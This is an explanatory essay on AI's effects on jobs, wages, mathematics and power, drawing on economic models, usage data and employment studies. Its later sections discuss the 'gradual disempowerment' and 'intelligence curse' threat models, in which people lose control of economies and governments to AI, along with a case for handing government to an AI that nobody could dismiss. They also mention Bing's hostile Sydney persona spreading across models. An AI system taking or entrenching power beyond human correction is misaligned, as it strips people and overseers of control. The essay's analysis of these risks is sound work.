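How long this stage lasts depends partly on what inventors try to build. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. When machines do things people cannot do, workers still have work to do alongside them and can bargain for some of the gains. Workers lose that bargaining power if machines do the work people already do, and with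 it much of the political influence they would need to change course.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating human workers is unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. This is a good reason to want machines that do new things, but those machines may also be able to replace workers. An AI that can help discover a vaccine may also be able to do a laboratory technician's job.

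Economists who study what steers inventors, a subject they call directed technical change, mainly point to profit. Inventors try to save on whatever is expensive, and they prefer to improve things that many customers use. When the American Civil War cut off most of Britain's usual cotton in the 1860s, mills bought more Indian cotton, which was harder to clean, and British inventors patented new machines to prepare it. In recent decades, companies in Germany, Japan and South Korea have automated partly because middle-aged production workers became scarce.

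Governments can change these incentives, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a worker would do a job for $90 but taxes on wages raise the cost to $110, while a machine costs $100 and its owner pays no tax on it. The company buys the machine, although the worker would have been cheaper without the tax. The United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. If it taxed them equally, companies would have less reason to automate jobs that people do about as cheaply. But directed technical change also helps explain why Barnett and colleagues are so confident. Because wages make up about half of American national income, few other costs offer inventors such a large saving.

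David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) gives an example of how buyers can influence a design. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. With numerical control, programmers in an office worked out the movements mathematically, and the machinist mainly loaded the machine and watched it. Numerical control received much more support. The US Air Force paid for much of the work on it and then bought machines for its suppliers. Noble argued that managers also preferred it because it took control of production away from unionised machinists.

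The Air Force chose numerical control for a technical reason, since it wanted complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand. Numerical control also failed to eliminate machinists, who still had to correct errors in the programs. So Noble's history does not prove that record-playback would have worked equally well, but it does show that a rich early customer can decide which design gets money and practical use, as the US Navy did with light-water reactors.

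Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar motive today. Suppose workers with rare skills receive $60 of every $100 a company earns, and its owners receive $40. A machine that made the workers easy to replace might reduce the total to $90 but leave the owners with $50. The owners would want the machine even though it would make the company less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame a belief, common among AI researchers, that the field's highest aim is a machine that exceeds every human ability. Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) add that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it before others do.

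Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policies for steering AI towards helping workers. They include public investment in AI for schools and hospitals, changes to the tax code, more competition between technology companies, a greater say for workers, and protection against companies that take workers' expertise without paying for it. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American think tank AEI, replies that millions of business decisions will determine what happens to jobs, and that no plan from Washington can control them. Policy can't control each of those decisions, but the tax code already encourages companies to automate, so leaving it unchanged also affects what they build.

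Drago puts more faith in customers. He expects automation to create what he calls a countermarket, in which people who fear losing their jobs pay for AI that keeps them competitive. There are more workers than employers, so companies that sell to workers could learn faster from their customers, and their costs might fall with experience, as happened with solar panels. He warns that this market will shrink if many people lose their incomes first, so he wants to start now. His own company is working on AI that learns what one person knows and answers only to that person.

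A worker can buy an excellent AI assistant and still lose her job, because her employer decides who does the work and may find a machine cheaper than her wages. Drago's personal AI avoids this only by changing how she makes a living. If it does the work using her knowledge and she collects the fee, she earns money as an owner, as a landlord does. AI has still replaced her labour, even if she is glad of the income.

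### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Andreessen thinks people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a computer can write 20 reports or answer 100 letters, while a person can write one report or answer ten letters. The computer is better at both. But if the person spends an hour answering ten letters, she saves the computer six minutes, enough to write two more reports. She could have written only one in that hour. So both she and the computer's owner can gain if she answers letters.

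This does not guarantee that she can live on her pay. Nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than the price of the six minutes of computer time it saves. If computer time costs $100 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If the price falls to $1, she can earn at most ten cents, although her comparative advantage in answering letters is the same as before. Training and supervising her might then cost more than she saves.

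Horses had a comparative advantage too, in the jobs where they were least inferior to tractors. But horses cost money to feed, and many farmers found that their horses' work was no longer worth the cost. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, so they may not need wages to survive, but comparative advantage does not ensure that they will keep their property or their vote.

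Cheap computers could also make other things cheaper, so ten cents might buy more than it does now. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, doubts that this will be enough, because people need land and energy, and machines would compete with them for both. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate from early 2025 that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett still favours automation because he expects most people to live well on investments, government support or charity.

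### Restrepo's economy without human bottlenecks

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, works out a more hopeful case in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use computing power to do every kind of useful work. He assumes that each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly huge, amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

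He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Unless the price of bottleneck work soars, an economy needs more of it to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy and doing science. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and literature, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly with human help, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

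Comparative advantage does not guarantee that computers will leave some kinds of work entirely to people. Suppose an economy needs both houses and meals to grow, and computers build the houses while people do all the cooking. As computing power grows, the supply of houses increases but the supply of meals does not. Meals eventually become so valuable that it becomes worthwhile to use some of the computing power for cooking. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, since a very large country may make both goods even when it trades with a small one.

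If all work is bottleneck work and every worker has the same skills, Restrepo's equation for output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *cL*)

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *L* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. Suppose there are 100 workers, *c* is 5, and *A* is $2 an hour. Each worker saves 5 units of computing power and so earns $10 an hour. If the economy has 500 units, it produces $2,000 an hour, and workers get half. With 9,500 units, it produces $20,000 an hour. Workers still earn $10 each, but their share of the total falls to 5 per cent, and it approaches zero as computing power continues to grow.

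Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If workers earned less in total with AGI, some of them could set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, employers would have to match what workers could earn there. But this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, its workers would have to outbid the owners of the machines for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to increase the supply of both, and that even without this, wages and income from land together would rise. A worker who rents her home could still be worse off, because the gains might go to landowners.

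The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds because it starts from an economy without any computing power. In *Discussion*, a response to the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partly automated economy. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that computing power will soon become cheap enough for full automation.

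The speed of automation also matters. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects companies to automate gradually, starting with the work that needs the least computing, which gives workers time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting only for better software, pay can drop suddenly when it arrives. The workers who lose most may be those who earned a premium because nobody could yet automate the last part of their job.

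The result would change if there were even one essential task that machines could never do. Moravec's paradox is that some things that are easy for people, such as moving around a cluttered room, are hard for computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that in a Cobb–Douglas economy, people would keep a fixed share of income if some essential physical work stayed beyond the reach of machines. If that work earned 30 per cent of income, people would go on receiving 30 per cent however much computing power there was. Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all essential work, and the people now building robots are trying to build machines that can do the physical part.

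Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, and people still pay to watch human chess players although a phone can beat them all. But such work cannot support everyone unless customers spend much of their money on it. Restrepo thinks AGI would also take away people's sense that others depend on their work. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

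### A tool or a way of using it

Long before computers can do everything, it may be hard to tell which systems assist workers. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives untrained staff such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do repairs. It makes the mechanics' training much less valuable, but opens the job to people who would have earned less elsewhere. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. Junior mechanics can then do work only senior ones used to do, so the senior ones face more competition. The third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft and hurts hardly anybody, because very few people do that work yet.

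So the same tool can augment one worker's job and threaten another's. It can also switch from one effect to the other when an employer uses it differently. An AI assistant called Empowerment Companion tells cleaning staff how to deal with stubborn stains and uses a camera to check that they have finished the job. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers through an app called Flex. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools are technically much alike, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They admit that employers might eventually make more money by using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

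Governments that want to subsidise AI that assists workers but not AI that replaces them have trouble telling the two apart. The economist Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he does not know what "pro-worker AI" means, even after reading a paper that sets out to define it. A city that paid for an AI assistant to help its cleaners might find a few years later that the assistant was being used to monitor them.

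Turning a tool into an agent may be easier still. A company that has bought a tool that works out the best action already has much of what it needs for an agent that takes that action. The machinists Noble described would have been harder to replace, because a factory with record-playback machines needed a skilled person to make the first copy of every new part, and a software update could not have removed that need.

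Rules about how employers use AI may protect workers longer than the software's design does. Hollywood screenwriters had welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but AI threatened to replace the skill that studios paid them for. After a long strike in 2023, they won an agreement that lets writers use AI if the studio consents. Studios cannot force them to use it or use AI-written drafts to reduce a writer's credit. But the agreement binds only the studios that signed it, and a company that has never hired union writers can still make films without them.

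## What AI is measured to be replacing

Few workers have an agreement like the screenwriters', so in most jobs the employer decides whether AI assists people or replaces them. To find out which employers are choosing, researchers have studied how people use AI, whom companies hire, and what AI can do without help. The results can conflict, because a company may keep its staff after AI takes over most of their tasks, or stop hiring before AI can do the whole job.

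### How people use Claude

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of its users' conversations. Claude itself sorts each conversation into one of five types, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user asks for something, such as an edited email, and then asks for changes. Anthropic (2026) counts the other three types as augmentation: task iteration, where the user and Claude work on something together; validation, where Claude checks the user's work; and learning.

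Use of Claude.ai, the version for ordinary users, has stayed split close to evenly between automation and augmentation. In September 2025 Anthropic put automation at about 50 per cent. By November, it found that automation had fallen to 45 per cent and augmentation had risen to 52 per cent. The trade publication PPC Land reports 53 per cent augmentation for February 2026. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate much more, with automation making up 77 per cent of their use in Anthropic's September 2025 report. That share had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

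These percentages count conversations, so they can understate how much work AI does alone. Suppose someone has nine two-minute conversations with Claude about her own writing, then starts a tenth with one instruction that takes it six hours to carry out. Nine of the ten conversations are augmentation, but 95 per cent of the time is automation. The percentages also don't show who would otherwise have done the work. A translator who asks Claude to translate a document may be saving herself an evening's work, while a manager who makes the same request may be using Claude instead of paying a translator.

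The June 2026 edition compares Claude's chat products with Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. The typical user goes back and forth with Claude 13 times to get a blog post or article in chat, but writes only one prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) also rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, mostly because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. People may therefore automate more just because they have switched products.

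In February 2026, Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and their conversations succeeded more often. If assistance is only a stage on the way to automation, people should delegate more as they get used to AI, so this is weak evidence against Barnett and colleagues. It is weak because early users may differ from later ones, and an experienced user's habits don't determine what her employer will buy.

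### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks. The workers favoured automation for 46 per cent of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. In 45 per cent of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks to start-ups' products, and 41 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

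The survey dates from the first half of 2025, when few of these workers had probably used an agent that could work for hours unaided. The workers also answered questions about one task at a time. An accountant might be happy to hand over data entry, invoices and expense claims, and then find that her employer needs half as many accountants.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and found similarly mixed wishes. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

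### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records suggest that the worry about junior workers was justified, though so far they have had trouble getting jobs rather than keeping them. In August 2025, three Stanford economists reported that young people's employment was falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their update a year later, follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do and divides them into five groups.

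Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19 per cent fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

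Companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but young workers already in those jobs leave or lose them less often than in 2022. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mostly for automation. An increase of one standard deviation in automation is associated with about 10 percentage points less growth in young people's employment. Occupations with a lot of augmentation show no such decline, and the number of workers over 40 in them has grown slightly faster.

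This is the best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters for jobs, but the economists warn that it does not prove AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The biggest problem is that education may explain much of the gap. In companies with records going back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

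Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. As evidence that AI is a cause, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, according to TechInformed. State of AI reports that they did find young people starting jobs in those occupations at a 14 per cent lower rate than before, a result they called "barely statistically significant". Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 McCrory still saw no significant effect on the American labour market as a whole, with unemployment at 4.2 per cent.

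Interviews with employers fit this pattern. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They also said AI was often most valuable when companies reorganised roles around it. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so the interviews leave out companies that tried AI and gave up.

### Inside an AI company

AI companies have gone further than most others in using AI to write code. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote about 90 per cent of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. These figures cover only the writing of code. A programmer's job also includes deciding what a program should do and checking whether it does it.

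Anthropic's own economists report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Each employee produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to keep track of it. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the typical employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

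Gwern expected this bottleneck to push companies into letting agents go ahead without asking. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it builds the agents and was growing fast, so other companies may take much longer to get there or may stop earlier.

Junior staff again lose out. Anthropic now hires for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Its co-founder Jack Clark explained to the magazine Reason that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. But people usually develop that intuition by spending years as juniors. One engineer told Anthropic that junior colleagues asked them questions less often because they went to Claude first. Each company can save money by leaving others to train beginners, but if they all do this, they will eventually run short of experienced people.

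### What AI can do without help

Employment figures lag behind what AI can do, so researchers also test AI directly on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

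AI can take work from freelancers even if it fails on most projects. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $60. A client who tries AI first and hires a professional when it fails pays, on average, $80 plus $600 times the chance of failure. That comes to $665 if AI succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, which is more than hiring the professional directly, and about $432 if it succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time. The client saves money once the success rate passes about 13 per cent, when professionals would still do most of the projects.

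The projects leave out much of what employees do. A freelancer on the index gets a complete brief and delivers a file, without having to question a client or work with a team. Epoch AI, the research group that the founders of Mechanize came from, tested models on its own staff's work instead. In the October round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of newer models, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

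Both results can be true because they use different standards. Epoch gives marks for each part of a task, so a research article can earn most of them and still miss the main finding, which was a common failure. The models also tended to stick with their first attempt and reuse existing ideas. The sample is only eleven tasks at one small organisation, though, and Epoch's staff may be harder to please than most customers because they know exactly what they want.

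The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that most jobs also involve dealing with other people or the physical world. So his definition is much narrower than Restrepo's, which covers every kind of useful work.

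### Whether people improve the result

If people working with AI do better than AI alone, employers have a reason to keep them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They fell furthest short on decisions, such as diagnosing an illness, and did better at creating things, such as text.

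Two of the experiments show why. When people and AI identified birds from photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together only 69 per cent. The people who knew birds could tell when to overrule the AI, while those judging reviews, who did barely better than chance, overruled it when it was right.

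Later medical trials gave similar results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. Language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the full description, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent. Many participants left out important details or did not recognise the right answer among the AI's suggestions.

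These trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models should leave fewer tasks where a person's judgement improves the answer. But the AI working alone was given relevant facts that a researcher had already written down, while a doctor in a clinic has to get them from a patient who may be frightened or confused. The models Epoch tested also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a human editor could still have improved the result by choosing the better work.

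### What AI has replaced in mathematics

AI has taken over difficult work faster in mathematics than in any other field. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given its AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases, with a very rough cost estimate of $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

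*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many possibilities, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

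*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls solving lists of problems a "crude metric". A problem's status can change without a new discovery. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. He and his contributors changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier. Still, rediscovered papers can't explain the solutions to 32 of the most discussed problems in mathematics.

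Mathematicians used to admire finding a proof more than any other part of their work. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, describes how they gave it up in steps, first asking ChatGPT to check a bibliography or proofread a calculation, then to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. She compares this to doping, and partly blames a profession that had come to reward prizes and publication counts over its shared purpose.

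AI has not replaced the ideas it learned from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative", and recognised in both a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. People also still chose many of the questions, and Bloom had to work out what Erdős meant when a problem was ambiguous. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of class groups in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

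People may not always be the ones who decide which questions matter. OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list that AI systems had ranked, so AI is already helping to make that decision. As with the chess teams, a person's guidance may help for a few years and then start to make the results worse.

A room is just as clean if a robot cleaned it and nobody knows how, but nobody can understand mathematics on a mathematician's behalf. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He admits that people could leave this to AI as well. If they did, they might still get the applications, but not the human knowledge that Hurka values.

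djbinder compares mathematicians to professional Go players, who were shaken when a computer beat them but can still compete against each other. A theorem needs proving only once, so a mathematician who reaches it second has much less to show for it. Young mathematicians have noticed. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before the October release.

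The survey measured expectations. Universities may keep employing mathematicians to teach even if they no longer need them to prove theorems. But students have usually learned to understand mathematics by struggling to prove things themselves, with a small result of their own as the reward. A university that wants people who understand the new proofs may have to pay them to spend years on problems that a machine could solve within hours.

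## Handing decisions to AI

A university can pay people to understand a machine's proofs because somebody there still controls the budget. On a larger scale, people might let AI do most of the work in an economy while keeping the authority to decide what the work is for. Shareholders are already in a somewhat similar position. They may never have visited the factory they partly own, but together they can dismiss the people who run it.

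So people can have authority without doing the work. It is less clear that they could keep it for long, because much of it may come from others needing their work.

### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people keep economies, cultures and governments working in their interest. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and arguing in public. The second is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a government without it.

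A café opens on a street because people who work nearby can pay for coffee. If AI did their work, less money would reach them, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. In the milder version, people live well on investments or government payments while AI increasingly decides what the economy produces. In the severe version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

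Culture has also depended on people. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, once had several thousand members and now have only a few, because a sect whose members have no children can last only by winning converts. Ideas would no longer face that limit if AI systems could spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

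Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. Women had campaigned for the vote for decades, and the government's need for their work made them harder to refuse.

AI could remove a government's financial reason to pay for education. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training a student, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. If it taxes earnings at 30 per cent, it gets $15,000 back, a profit of $5,000. If AI does most of the work and the training raises her earnings by only $10,000, the government gets $3,000 back and loses $7,000. It may still pay for the training because her parents vote or because ministers think education is good in itself. Students may do a similar calculation and decide against training for a job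 even before AI can do it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these losses makes the others worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. Those people now depend on the government, which depends on the companies. The companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. If the unemployed protest, human police officers might refuse to attack them, but automated police might not. People as a whole could lose their influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

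### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and, like the blogger Keller, compares AI to oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lives off oil does not need productive taxpayers, so it has little financial reason to build schools and fair courts. Drago and Laine expect AI to have this effect everywhere, and more severely, because oil runs out and people have to pump and guard it, while AI keeps improving and could eventually run the pumps, the army and the ministries.

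Drago and Laine argue that governments would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents always want human teachers, as people often say they will. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If governments began to rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, the curse would be taking effect.

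But oil has had very different effects in different countries. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and both were desperately poor in the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when staying in power requires it. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

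This explanation makes the comparison with AI more worrying in one way, because an automated army would give rulers less reason to fear rebellion. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, is more encouraging. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. A government can therefore keep serving people after it stops needing their taxes, at least while it still needs them to run the country.

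The two accounts differ over who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine mostly expect a few people to control the AI and neglect everyone else, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people at the top may lose control, because they will rely on AI to tell them what is happening and what to do. Giving everyone a share in AI companies would help a good deal in the first case, but in the second it might leave millions of shareholders owning companies that none of them could direct.

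### Whether people would push back

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could instead prevent the feared outcome, by leading people to strike, vote for limits or refuse to use it. The paper uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating very advanced AI.

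The United States shows signs of such a reaction. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than who governs them, but local opposition can still slow AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people resist with strikes, votes and protests, and that these work best while somebody needs the people involved. Hollywood's screenwriters won their agreement in 2023 because studios could not make most films and programmes without them. A strike by people whom nobody employs would disrupt very little. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it also suggests that people should not wait too long to resist.

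Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet many rich countries spend more public money on pensions than on schools, largely because pensioners vote. People can therefore keep a lot of influence after employers stop needing them. However, today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own one day. No country has yet run a democracy in which nearly everyone is retired, so we do not know whether votes would be enough to protect people in one.

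Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems can own, and developing AI delegates that argue for the people they represent. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence. Drago and Laine are more hopeful. They want stronger democratic institutions, AI that answers to individual users, and better defences against attacks that use AI, which would give governments less excuse to concentrate power.

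### Government as a service

Gradual disempowerment would happen without anybody choosing it. Some people think it would be better to hand over power deliberately, to an AI they had good reason to trust. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who had written about Moloch twelve years earlier, defended this idea in his essay "Against Against Handover". He treats government as a service that AI may one day provide. On this view, people need not insist on governing themselves if a machine would do it better, just as most do not insist on purifying their own water.

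Handover could mean that a parliament passes laws drafted by AI, or that a minister lets AI run a department but keeps the right to switch it off. Alexander compares several versions, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the fifth, which he calls "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them, he would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

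Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay, and she was struck by how calmly people there accepted such a future. A man who builds AI at a large company told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a machine but could see no other outcome. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She thinks people could survive in comfort and still lose much of what makes human life worth preserving, because they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going.

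The comparison with a water company helps show what she and Alexander disagree about. Customers who dislike their water can complain to a regulator, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulator. Nearly everyone also agrees on what clean water is, but people disagree about how much the rich owe the poor and whether a country should go to war. An AI would have to take sides on such questions, because there is no neutral measure of governing "better".

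Alexander could point out that democracies already let unelected experts make important decisions, often with good results. Central banks set interest rates, and judges overrule ministers. But a parliament can change a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank, whereas an AI that nobody could dismiss would be more like an absolute monarch.

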